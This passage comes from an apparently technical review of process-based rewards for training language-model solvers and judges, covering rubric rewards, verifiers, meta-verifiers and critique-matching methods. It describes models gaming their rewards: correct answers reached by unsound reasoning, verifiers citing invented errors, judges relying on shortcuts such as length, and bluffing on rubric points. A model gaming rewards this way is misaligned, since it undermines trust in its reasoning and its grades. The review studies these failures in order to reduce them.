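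| According to annotators | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 403 | 457 |
| Correct answers with sound reasoning | 251 | 304 |
| Share of correct answers with unsound reasoning | 38% | 33% |

Sound solutions became about a fifth more common, but the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning fell by only about four percentage points, which could be due to chance.

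The paper's headline figure is a 71% reduction in Miracle Steps, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions also fell, from 232 to 113. These counts come from Gemini's labels. Mang and colleagues excluded solutions to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, because the rubric reward could not have corrected them. This is reasonable for studying how the reward works, but the 71% therefore excludes the errors the rubric misses.

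Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. On the reflection problem, the rubric-trained model reached a proper solution using the fact that applying the process twice returns the point to its original position. It then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary final check. Longer derivations leave more room for such slips, and under a strict count each one counts the same as a Miracle Step.

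### Rewarding individual steps

Under GRPO, a single score for the whole solution still gives its good and bad steps the same advantage. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, used a model to check each step of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with a correct answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, and an outcome reward would have reinforced them. Half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and an outcome reward would have discouraged them.

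The method assigns each rubric item to a step in the solution. GPT-5 first produces several solutions to a problem, then writes the rubric by comparing those that reach the right answer with those that don't. The items describe good standard practice, known errors, or optional extras such as a cross-check. During training, a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, checks whether each item applies and identifies the step it applies to. Satisfying the standard-practice items can add up to 0.8 to the reward, so if there are four, each is worth 0.2. Committing every listed error subtracts 1.0.

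The points for each step are then summed and compared with those for the same step number in other attempts at the problem. The advantage of token $t$, in step $k$ of attempt $i$, becomes

$$\hat{A}_i^{(t)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} + \bar{d}_{k,i}.$$

The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage, where $r_i$ depends mostly on whether the answer is correct. The second is the step's normalized rubric score. A wrong step in a successful solution can now have a lower advantage than the steps around it. One weakness is that the third step of one attempt may be compared with the third step of another even when the two do quite different things.

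On six mathematical benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 72.5% with this method, 69.0% with one rubric score for the whole solution, and 67.3% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that rewards final answers. Xie and colleagues otherwise copied DAPO's settings. The 32-billion-parameter solver improved less, averaging 75.8% with this method, 73.1% with the single rubric score, and 72.3% with DAPO.

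The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is much weaker. On AIME 2025, all 14 correct answers from the 8-billion-parameter solver had only correct steps, compared with 10 of 12 under the whole-solution score. Finding no unsound reasoning in only 14 solutions is still compatible with a true rate as high as 20%.

Rahman and colleagues also got better final answers by basing the reward on a model's assessment of the steps. A 7-billion-parameter solver averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks when its reward came from a checker that wrote out its reasons for every step, and 43.9% when the reward compared its answer with the correct one. With a checker that labelled the steps without giving reasons, the solver averaged 44.1%, almost no improvement, although this checker was slightly better at finding errors on ProcessBench than the one that gave reasons.

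### A grader that invents errors

A proof may have no final answer to compare with a known one, so someone has to read it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model they call a verifier to do this. It writes an analysis listing any problems, then gives the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs in the same way. The verifier's reward was at first the product of a check on its output format and

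$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where $s'$ is its score for a proof and $s$ is the mathematicians' score.

Neither factor in the reward depends on the problems the verifier lists. If a proof deserves 0 because of a gap in its last step, a verifier that gives it 0 for an imaginary mistake in the first step still receives the full reward. Shao and colleagues identified this as a critical weakness and addressed it with a second model, the meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, then checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. The meta-verifier works in four stages.

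1. Shao and colleagues train an initial verifier with the reward above.
2. Mathematicians rate its analyses 0, 0.5 or 1 for accuracy and justification.
3. The meta-verifier learns to predict these ratings. It has to summarize the faults in an analysis before rating it, and its reward has the same form as the verifier's.
4. The verifier trains further, with the meta-verifier's rating $R_{\text{meta}}$ as an additional factor:

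$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The table applies this to four made-up analyses of a proof that deserves 0. All have the right format, and the ratings are illustrative.

| Analysis | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Old reward (advantage) | New reward (advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0 and identifies the real gap | 1 | 1 | 1 (+0.90) | 1 (+1.68) |
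| Gives 0 for an invented error | 1 | 0 | 1 (+0.90) | 0 (−0.76) |
| Gives 0.5 and calls the real gap minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 (−0.30) | 0.25 (−0.15) |
| Gives 1 and finds no problems | 0 | 0 | 0 (−1.51) | 0 (−0.76) |

Training with the new reward discourages the invented error, which the old reward would have reinforced as strongly as the real one. Because the new reward multiplies its factors, a persuasive analysis can't make up for a completely wrong score.

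On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. This suggests that a grader's reasons can improve without its scores becoming more accurate. But the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured the quality, so some of the increase may come from analyses that match what it rewards. Fresh ratings by mathematicians would be better evidence.

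The meta-verifier doesn't need a reference critique. In preference judging, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that models were poor at assessing critiques without one. Critiques of proofs are easier to assess because the meta-verifier can check a claim such as "step 3 divides by zero" against the proof itself, and Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported problem is easier than finding it. Their meta-verifier had also trained on expert ratings, unlike the general-purpose models that Wang and colleagues tested.

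### Errors that no grader reports

Meta-verification can reject an invented problem, but it can't find a real one that the verifier overlooked. Shao and colleagues reduce this risk by running the verifier many times on each new proof. If meta-verification confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof gets a score of 1. The remaining proofs go to human experts or are dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

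Running a verifier repeatedly helps only if some of the runs detect the error. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely followed the DeepSeekMath-V2 reward design to train one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, and included about 52,000 examples of meta-verification in the training data for another. Their system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Its internal verifier had estimated about 32 points, as had a separate panel of models. Both gave too much credit to the solutions to problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot, which more runs of similar models would not remove.

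### Matching a grader's reasons to expert annotations

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks a grader's reasons against errors that human experts found. The experts annotated 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. In each flawed proof, they marked the first fatal error, which breaks the argument, and any earlier recoverable errors, which a small correction would fix. They also wrote a comment explaining what was wrong.

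Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the grader's list of errors with these annotations. A reported error counts as a match only if it is in the right step, has materially the same explanation and is supported by the text of the proof. The grader then gets one of four marks.

| Mark | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | It correctly accepts the proof, or it rejects a flawed proof and finds every relevant error without adding significant false ones. |
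| 0.75 | It rejects a flawed proof and finds the first fatal error, but misses a recoverable one or adds a few minor false ones. |
| 0.5 | It rejects a flawed proof but misses the fatal error or relies heavily on false ones. |
| 0 | It accepts a flawed proof or rejects a correct one. |

One of the proofs tries to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. Step 9 assumes without proof that a shortest curve exists, which is a fatal error, and step 5 has a harmless inconsistency in a sign convention. A grader that reports both errors gets 1.0, and one that reports only step 9 gets 0.75. A grader that rejects the proof only because of the sign inconsistency gets 0.5, since it reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, like a preference judge that picks the better answer because of its bullet points.

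Comparing lists is much easier than grading proofs. When gpt-oss-120b could see the expert annotations, it agreed with human assessments of the match 96.7% of the time, but as a grader it rejected only 38.7% of the flawed proofs. The table compares it with some other models available in mid-2026. The average mark per correct rejection is the third column divided by the second.

| Grader | Flawed proofs rejected | Average mark on flawed proofs (out of 100) | Average mark per correct rejection | Correct proofs accepted |
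|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 55.1 | 0.75 | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8 | 0.79 | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1 | 0.80 | 94.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0 | 0.83 | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0 | 0.92 | 96.4% |

GPT-5.5 rejected more of the flawed proofs than any other model, but often with incomplete or wrong reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of them, though its reasons were usually good when it did reject one. The average scores for these reasons understate how often a model correctly rejected a proof for the wrong reason, because such a rejection still gets half marks. GPT-5.5's average of 0.75 is consistent with anywhere from none to half of its correct rejections being of this kind. GPT-5.5 also rejected many correct proofs. In 94 of the 95 such cases that Kong and colleagues analysed, it had treated something minor,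 such as a conventional omission or choice of notation, as a serious error.

Kong and colleagues also used the four marks as the reward for training a 35-billion-parameter grader with GRPO. They compared it with a version rewarded only for its verdict, using 94 proofs that weren't used to train either grader. The grader rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1% of the flawed proofs and accepted 66.1% of the correct ones, compared with 67.3% and 65.5% for the other. Better reasons seem to have come with slightly better verdicts, but the difference amounts to only a handful of proofs. The comparison covers only verdicts, so it doesn't show how much the reasons improved.

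Rewarding the reasons raised the combined score for accepting correct proofs and rejecting flawed ones from 66.4 to 69.0. Adding more annotated proofs and repaired correct ones, and accepting a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks, then raised the score to 82.1.

This reward is more lenient towards false-positive reasoning than the one in DeepSeekMath-V2, where a correct score supported only by invented errors can receive no reward. It also gives full reward for accepting a correct proof, regardless of the grader's analysis. A grader that can't tell whether a proof is sound would therefore get more reward on average by accepting it than by rejecting it for an invented reason, unless more than two thirds of the proofs are flawed. The trained grader did not become more lenient, perhaps because the proofs chosen for annotation were mostly flawed. On a more balanced set, the same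 reward could train a grader to accept proofs it can't assess.

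## Rewarding a critique for agreeing with a reference critique

Critiques of everyday answers are harder to check than critiques of proofs, because a remark such as "A is better organized" can be true but unrelated to why people preferred A. In January and February 2026, three research groups proposed basing part of the judge's reward on how well each critique agrees with a reference critique.

All three methods use gating, so a wrong verdict gets no reward however good its critique is. They differ in how they compare the judge's critique with the reference critique and in how much reward a correct verdict gets when its critique is poor.

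### A bonus for resembling a human critique

The first method is RM-NLHF, short for Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback, by Wang and colleagues. It turns their measure of outcome-process inconsistency into a reward. GPT-5 mini computes the core-argument F1 score, $S(h, c)$, of the judge's critique $c$ against the human critique $h$. The judge's reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is correct and } S(h,c) \le 0.5 \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is correct and } S(h,c) > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

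The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus.

Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 46 of the 49 hand-labelled critiques correctly by measuring recall, the share of all the human's points that the judge had made. GPT-5 mini's core F1 classified 42 correctly. But Gemini cost $15 per million tokens against GPT-5 mini's $2, and rewarding recall alone encourages a judge to write as many points as it can. Choosing GPT-5 mini's core F1 means that the bonus is wrong for roughly one critique in seven.

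In a first test, Wang and colleagues trained two small reasoning models on HelpSteer3 for 150 steps. From about step 70 onward, the judges trained with the bonus picked the better answer more often than those rewarded only for their verdicts.

### Predicting the bonus where no human critique exists

Of the 164,062 pairs in the full training set, only 36,255 (22%) came with human critiques. The simplest solution would be to give the bonus on those pairs and reward only the verdict on the rest. Wang and colleagues tried this by hiding half of the HelpSteer3 critiques, and the judge did worse than one rewarded only for its verdicts on every pair. They blame conflicting reward signals but did not test this explanation separately.

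They instead trained a meta-judge, MetaRM, to predict the reward. MetaRM is a copy of the judge with the word-producing layer replaced by one that outputs a number.

1. Before reinforcement learning, the untrained judge assesses each pair with a human critique eight times. The meta-judge learns to predict the rewards of these judgements from the prompt, the two answers and the judge's critique.
2. In each training step, the judge assesses a batch containing both kinds of pair.
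3. The formula above gives the rewards for pairs with human critiques, and the meta-judge trains on these new examples.
4. The updated meta-judge scores the judgements of the remaining pairs.
5. The judge learns from both sets of rewards.

The meta-judge's prediction $M$ covers the whole reward, so a correct verdict on a pair without a human critique earns

$$R' = 1 + \max(0, M - 1).$$

A prediction of 1.3 gives a bonus of 0.3, and any prediction of 1 or less gives no bonus. The bonus can therefore be partial on these pairs, but it is all or nothing on pairs with human critiques.

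The third step updates the meta-judge as the judge trains, because the judge's critiques become less like the ones the meta-judge first learned from. A frozen meta-judge was about as accurate as an updated one at first but deteriorated during training. The table shows how the choice affected the judges' average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Reward on pairs without human critiques | 7B judge (Qwen) | 8B judge (Llama) |
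|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Frozen meta-judge | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Updated meta-judge | 55.5% | 63.6% |

Having a meta-judge made more difference than updating it. When Wang and colleagues updated it more aggressively, by doubling its learning rate and training it on each batch twice, the 7B judge's average fell to 54.1%, below the result with a frozen meta-judge.

### Multiplying by the quality of the reasons

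The second method comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by another team of Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues later named it RC-GRPO, after rationale consistency and the training algorithm. A model matches the judge's ranked reasons to the human ones, as it does when measuring rationale consistency, but the score is now the average precision,

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k} P_k \, I_k,$$

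where $n$ is the number of human reasons, $I_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. Matches near the top of the list earn more than matches further down.

One of the paper's examples asks for a list of fighting moves for the video-game character Valencia Inferno. The human reviewers criticized the worse answer for calling the setting "streets of anger" instead of Streets of Rage, formatting its lists inconsistently, and leaving out a section on unique abilities. Three versions of the judge each gave five reasons.

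| Judge | Which of its reasons matched | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2nd | (1/2) / 3 = 0.17 |
| Trained on verdicts only | None | 0 |
| Trained with RC-GRPO | 1st, 3rd and 5th | (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.76 |

The RC-GRPO judge found all three faults but would have scored 1 only if it had listed them first. Its other two reasons were real misspellings that the reviewers had not listed, "novelists" for "movelist" and "Valcia" for "Valencia". These reasons lowered the score by pushing the matching reasons down the list. Unmatched reasons after the last match do not lower the score.

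The final reward multiplies the two scores:

$$R = \text{AP} \times R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

A correct verdict with no matching reasons earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict.

The matching is not always convincing. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks how to stop a Python conversion tool from adding certain imports. The reviewers objected that answer A's method turns off all imports instead of only the unwanted ones. The paper counts this point as found because the judge said A doesn't mention adjusting imports by hand, which is a different complaint. Such mistakes may average out when researchers compare models, but in training each one changes the reward for a whole critique.

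### Requiring the meta-judge's approval

R-Align, by Lai and colleagues, uses the simplest reward. The meta-judge reads the reference critique and decides whether the judge's critique names the deciding factors, with $v = 1$ for a pass and $v = 0$ for a fail:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict is correct and } v = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

GPT-OSS-120B serves as the meta-judge during training, because Lai and colleagues considered Gemini 3 Pro too expensive for assessing every judgement.

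Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference critique for every training pair, using the label alone when there were no reviewers' comments. R-Align therefore needs no separate procedure for pairs without human critiques.

### What each reward does to a shortcut

Suppose a judge assesses the same pair four times. One judgement has the correct verdict and a sound critique of quality 0.8. Two have the correct verdict but rely on a shortcut, such as the answer's length, with critiques of quality 0.2. The fourth has the wrong verdict. The table gives each reward, with the GRPO advantage in brackets. The additive reward is $1 + 0.5 \times \text{quality}$ for a correct verdict, and the strict reward is given only for the judgement with the sound critique.

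| Reward | Sound critique, correct | Shortcut, correct (each of two) | Wrong verdict | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−1.73) | 0.75 |
| Additive, as in RM-NLHF | 1.4 (+0.94) | 1.1 (+0.37) | 0 (−1.69) | 0.9 |
| Multiplicative, as in RC-GRPO | 0.8 (+1.67) | 0.2 (−0.33) | 0 (−1.00) | 0.3 |
| Strict, as in R-Align | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.25 |

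All three process rewards give a shortcut less than a sound critique, but their effects on training differ. Under the additive reward, a shortcut still earns more than the mean, so training makes it more likely. The all-or-nothing bonus that RM-NLHF uses on pairs with human critiques has the same effect, with rewards of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0. The multiplicative reward makes a shortcut less likely, though it discourages a wrong verdict more. The strict reward gives a shortcut the same reward as a wrong verdict.

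These results depend on the other judgements in the group. Let $s$ be the number of sound judgements and $w$ the number of wrong verdicts, with the same quality scores as before. A shortcut's reward is below the mean if

- $0.3s > 1.1w$ for the additive reward, so there must be almost four sound judgements for every wrong verdict
- $0.6s > 0.2w$ for the multiplicative reward, so there must be more than one sound judgement for every three wrong verdicts
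- $s > 0$ for the strict reward.

The number of shortcuts cancels out. In a group of eight with one wrong verdict, the additive reward would discourage shortcuts only if at least four of the other seven critiques were sound.

If every verdict in the group is correct, all three rewards favor the sound critiques over the shortcuts. The size of the additive bonus then doesn't matter, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1.4, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. An additive bonus should therefore improve critiques mainly on pairs the judge already gets right, where the outcome reward gives no signal.

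In the opposite case, a group has three shortcuts, one wrong verdict and no sound critique. The additive rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 0, and the multiplicative ones are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. After normalization, both give each shortcut an advantage of +0.58, the same as the outcome reward does. Multiplying by quality therefore doesn't stop a judge from learning a shortcut on pairs where it never finds a better reason. The strict reward is 0 for all four, so it doesn't reinforce the shortcut, but the judge also learns nothing from its three correct verdicts.

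Lai and colleagues trained with PPO, where a second model estimates the expected reward, so these group calculations don't apply to R-Align directly. The conclusion is similar, because a shortcut's reward of 0 is below any positive estimate.

Strictness is a disadvantage when the reference is wrong or incomplete. A judge may give a true and important reason that the reference lacks. The strict reward then scores the judge's correct verdict the same as a wrong one, and so does the multiplicative reward if none of the judge's other reasons match. The additive reward still gives it 1. The best reward should therefore depend on whether shortcuts or faulty references are the bigger problem. The three papers don't settle this, because they use different data and references. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* does compare multiplying with adding, but its additive version also rewards reasons when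 the verdict is wrong.

### Effects on accuracy

Each group compared its judge with one trained only on verdicts. For the 7B judge, the RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 0.6481 over seven benchmarks with the process reward and 0.6158 without it. But the seven scores listed for the judge trained with the process reward average 0.6344, so the improvement is about 1.9 points, not 3.2. Accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks, with gains ranging from 0.4 points on LitBench, a set of creative-writing comparisons, to 3.2 points on RewardBench 2.

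The correction also weakens another of the paper's conclusions. Wang and colleagues found that training the meta-judge only on HelpSteer3 worked better than adding verdict labels from other datasets, but adding them gave an average of 0.6332, which is not really different from 0.6344.

The 32B RM-NLHF judge averaged 0.7296, compared with 0.7037 for the RM-R1 judge and 0.7009 for the RRM judge, both built on the same starting model. Those judges had different training data, so the process reward may not explain the gap.

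RC-GRPO produced larger gains.

| Judge | Benchmark | Outcome only | RC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The larger judge got 22 more of JudgeBench's 350 pairs right. Knowledge questions accounted for 12 of these, coding for 8 and reasoning for 2, while its mathematics score stayed the same. On RM-Bench, its biggest improvement was in chat, from 68.7% to 74.9%. Wang and colleagues take the coding results as a sign that the judge had learned to verify code instead of guessing from its appearance. That would fit the gains on both benchmarks, although they don't test it directly.

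R-Align had little effect on accuracy, except that the 14B judge improved from 88.1% to 92.0% on RewardBench 2. That judge's accuracy rose by less than a point on HelpSteer3 and not at all on PPE-Preference. The 8B judge's accuracy never changed by more than 0.6 points.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues trained their own versions of RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO and found almost no gain in accuracy. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks, six of which RM-NLHF's developers had also used.

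| Judge | Outcome only | RC-GRPO | RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.93% | 65.86% | 66.25% |
| Gemma3-12B | 67.44% | 66.60% | 67.21% |

RC-GRPO can use only pairs with human critiques, so it had 12,000 training pairs here, while the other two methods had 60,000. It still came within a point of the outcome-only judge, which is arguably a good result with a fifth of the data. RM-NLHF trained on the full 60,000 pairs, and it gained 0.3 points with one model and lost 0.2 with the other.

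Li and colleagues were testing methods that competed with their own, so they had less reason to tune them carefully. They also updated only small add-on layers and ran Qwen3-4B without long reasoning, unlike the original experiments. Still, the results suggest that these rewards don't reliably improve accuracy.

### Effects on the critiques

The effects on critiques are larger. The table adds R-Align's spurious correctness rates to those of the untrained and outcome-only judges.

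| Judge and test set | Before training | Outcome only | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 24.6% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 45.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% |

On HelpSteer3, the 14B judge got 54.0% of items right with a sound critique, compared with 40.1% after outcome-only training. But more than a quarter of its correct verdicts still had an unsound critique. For GPT-5 with reasoning, that share was 11.7% without any such training, so a stronger model may help more than a better reward.

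Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference critiques for both training and testing, so R-Align's judges may have partly learned which reasons Gemini tends to give. Comparing the judges' critiques with human reviewers' reasons would be a better test.

RC-GRPO's evaluation does use human reasons. The table shows rationale consistency.

| Test set | Before training | Outcome only | RC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
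| HelpSteer3-Atomic | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
| CW-Atomic (creative writing) | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |

The improvement over the untrained model was 0.121 on HelpSteer3-Atomic but only 0.014 on creative writing, which different annotators had assessed. With 207 creative-writing pairs, a gain that small could be noise. The gain over the outcome-only judge on creative writing was much larger, at 0.085. The process reward seems to have kept the judge's reasons from getting worse on unfamiliar tasks without making them much better.

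The judge's reasons also became more specific. Before training, 93.6% cited concrete evidence from the answers. The figure fell to 45.4% with outcome-only training and rose to 98.7% with RC-GRPO. Single-sided praise, which was common after outcome-only training, made up only 0.05% of the RC-GRPO judge's reasons. These figures don't show whether the cited evidence was accurate.

All three methods used HelpSteer3 for both training and testing, which may have inflated their results on it. After removing ties, multilingual items and duplicates from the dataset, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that about 918 of the remaining 1,553 validation pairs were identical to training pairs. The appendix of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also describes HelpSteer3-Atomic as a dataset for both training and evaluation.

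If the overlap remained, some judges were rewarded during training for finding the same reasons they were later tested on. Outcome-only judges would have seen the same pairs without being rewarded for their reasons, so the comparison would favor the process rewards. The results on RewardBench 2, PPE-Preference and creative writing are therefore more informative than those on HelpSteer3.

### The cost of references

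Comparing critiques slows training. For RM-NLHF's 7B judge, a training step took 156 seconds with an outcome reward and 289 seconds if training paused until GPT-5 mini had scored the critiques. Scoring critiques while the judge was still writing others reduced this to 196 seconds, 26% more than with the outcome reward. For the 32B judge, the increase was 17%, from 655 to 766 seconds. Using GPT-5 mini also costs money. None of the methods slows the finished judge, because only training requires the comparison.

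The supply of reference critiques is a bigger constraint, because most existing datasets contain only labels and RC-GRPO can't use them. Wang and colleagues argue that recording reasons adds little work for annotators, who already compare the answers to choose one. That may be true for new data, but they also acknowledge that their own annotations were costly, with expert annotators and several rounds of quality control.

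It rejects model-written references for now, because even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Lai and colleagues used such references for most of their training data. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because Gemini was given the label and R-Align requires only the deciding factors. But where the label is doubtful, R-Align may reward the judge for repeating a justification that Gemini invented. Testing R-Align's judges on CW-Atomic would help show whether training on Gemini's references teaches them the reasons that people give.

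RM-NLHF's meta-judge extends human critiques to other data, but it learned what makes a good critique only from HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues warn that it may not work for groups whose preferences differ, for example between regions or cultures.

### Learning from a critique without scoring it

All three methods reduce the comparison to one number for the whole critique. A score of 0.2 doesn't show which point the judge missed or which sentence was irrelevant. Hong and colleagues instead use the human critique in a method called self-distillation.

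1. The judge writes its critique and verdict without seeing the human reasons.
2. A slowly updated copy of the judge reads the same text, but with the human reasons added to the prompt.
3. At each position, training moves the judge's probabilities for the next token towards those of the copy.

In one example, the judge was assessing two stories and gave an 83% probability to naming "originality" as a criterion. The human reviewer had stressed verifiable details. When the copy of the judge was given this review, it spread its probability over alternatives such as "correctness" and "fidelity". This corrected the judge at the point where it chose the wrong criterion, which a single score for the critique can't do.

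Hong and colleagues got the best results by training only on the 30% of positions where reading the human reasons widened the judge's alternatives most or narrowed them least. They suggest that training on the other positions encourages the judge to memorize particular phrases. Their 30B judge scored 87.76% on RM-Bench, slightly above RC-GRPO's 87.1%. But it started from a different version of the model, and their outcome-only judge also scored higher, at 85.78% against 84.9%. Both methods therefore improved on outcome-only training by about two points.

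Short human explanations also worked better than detailed rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.8, which were almost eight times as long. The 4B judge averaged 79.0% accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 with the human explanations and 77.7% with the rubrics. Hong and colleagues measured accuracy and the variety of criteria their judges used but didn't check the critiques behind correct verdicts, so it is unclear whether self-distillation reduces false-positive reasoning.

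## Rewarding a critique against a rubric

A rubric lists the points that a good critique of a particular pair should make, so it can show a judge which points its critique missed. In October 2026, Li and colleagues built a training method, EnGRICH, around such lists. Other groups give the judge a rubric as instructions for reaching its verdict, and most train the rubric writer on verdicts alone.

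### The case for rubrics

The first argument is that checking a critique for points named in a rubric is easier than judging the critique as a whole. The rubric states why one response in the pair is better, so the meta-judge only has to check whether the critique found those reasons, not work them out itself. In mathematics, gpt-oss-120b could match the errors a grader reported to an expert list almost perfectly, but it missed most flawed proofs on its own.

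Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, found a similar benefit when models look for errors in solvers' reasoning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet study failed attempts at coding, mathematics and chemical engineering problems and list about 250 typical errors for each field. When the same model used the list to classify new attempts as correct or incorrect, its accuracy rose by up to 11.6%, mainly because it caught more of the wrong ones. But it made two passes with the list and only one without it, so some of the gain may come from the extra pass. The attempts were also solutions to problems with right answers, not critiques of everyday writing.

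EnGRICH provides more direct evidence. Li and colleagues trained the model that checks critiques against rubrics on different numbers of human critiques, from none to 12,000. Its accuracy hardly changed, and they suggest that an ordinary model could do the checking without special training.

Point-by-point labels can also guide a revision. If a critique never mentions that answer B gets a sum wrong, the judge can receive exactly that point and try again.

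The third is coverage, because human critiques exist for only a small share of preference data, but a model trained on them can write rubrics for the rest. RM-NLHF's MetaRM also extends human critiques to new pairs, but it outputs only a number, whereas a person can read a generated rubric and check whether its points are true.

All three advantages depend on the rubric being right, and for most pairs another model has to write it.

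### How EnGRICH writes and checks a rubric

EnGRICH uses two helper models during training, a rubric generator and a verifier. Each is a small set of layers added to the same frozen base model that the judge uses. Li and colleagues prepare them in three steps.

1. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a reference rubric.
2. The generator learns to write such rubrics from the prompt and the two answers alone. It never sees the human critique or the label.
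3. The judge, before any training, writes critiques. Qwen3.7-Max labels how each critique treats each point of a generated rubric, and the verifier learns to predict these labels.

A rubric has one to five points, and each must make a specific claim about answer A or answer B that a reader could check. The verifier marks a point MATCH if the critique makes it fully and correctly, INCORRECT if the critique contradicts it, and MISSING otherwise. In an example from the verifier's instructions, answer B gives 3,009.6 for 50 × 4.18 × 12, and the rubric point is that B's multiplication is wrong.

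| Critique | Label |
|---|---|
| B miscalculates the product, which should be 2,508. | MATCH |
| B is less detailed. | MISSING |
| B calculates the result correctly. | INCORRECT |

The second critique might well lead to the correct verdict. If it did, it would get full credit under an outcome reward, but under the rubric it gets no credit for this point.

Hiding the label from the generator has a benefit. Unlike R-Align's reference critiques, its rubrics don't have to justify a doubtful label.

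However, the generator is no more capable than the judge it supervises, so its rubric points can be false. Suppose it writes four points and one is false. A critique that repeats all four gets full marks, while a careful critique that agrees with the three true points and contradicts the false one gets three MATCH labels and one INCORRECT. A verifier that compares critiques only with the rubric can't correct this, because it doesn't check whether the points are true.

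### Keypoint-F1

Let $m$, $u$ and $e$ be the numbers of points marked MATCH, MISSING and INCORRECT. Precision is the share of the addressed points that the critique gets right, and recall is the share of all points that it gets right. Keypoint-F1 combines them:

$$P = \frac{m}{m+e}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{m+u+e}, \qquad q = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

The table works through some critiques of a pair with a five-point rubric.

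| Matched | Missing | Incorrect | Precision | Recall | Keypoint-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A wrong point lowers the score more than a missing one, which should discourage bluffing slightly. Suppose a judge has matched three points, missed one, and is unsure about the fifth. If it leaves the fifth out, it scores 0.75. If it commits to an answer, it scores 0.89 when right and 0.67 when wrong, so committing raises its expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 37.5%. Many points are of the form "B's calculation is wrong", where a coin flip would be right half the time, so guessing on them still has a higher expected score than saying nothing.

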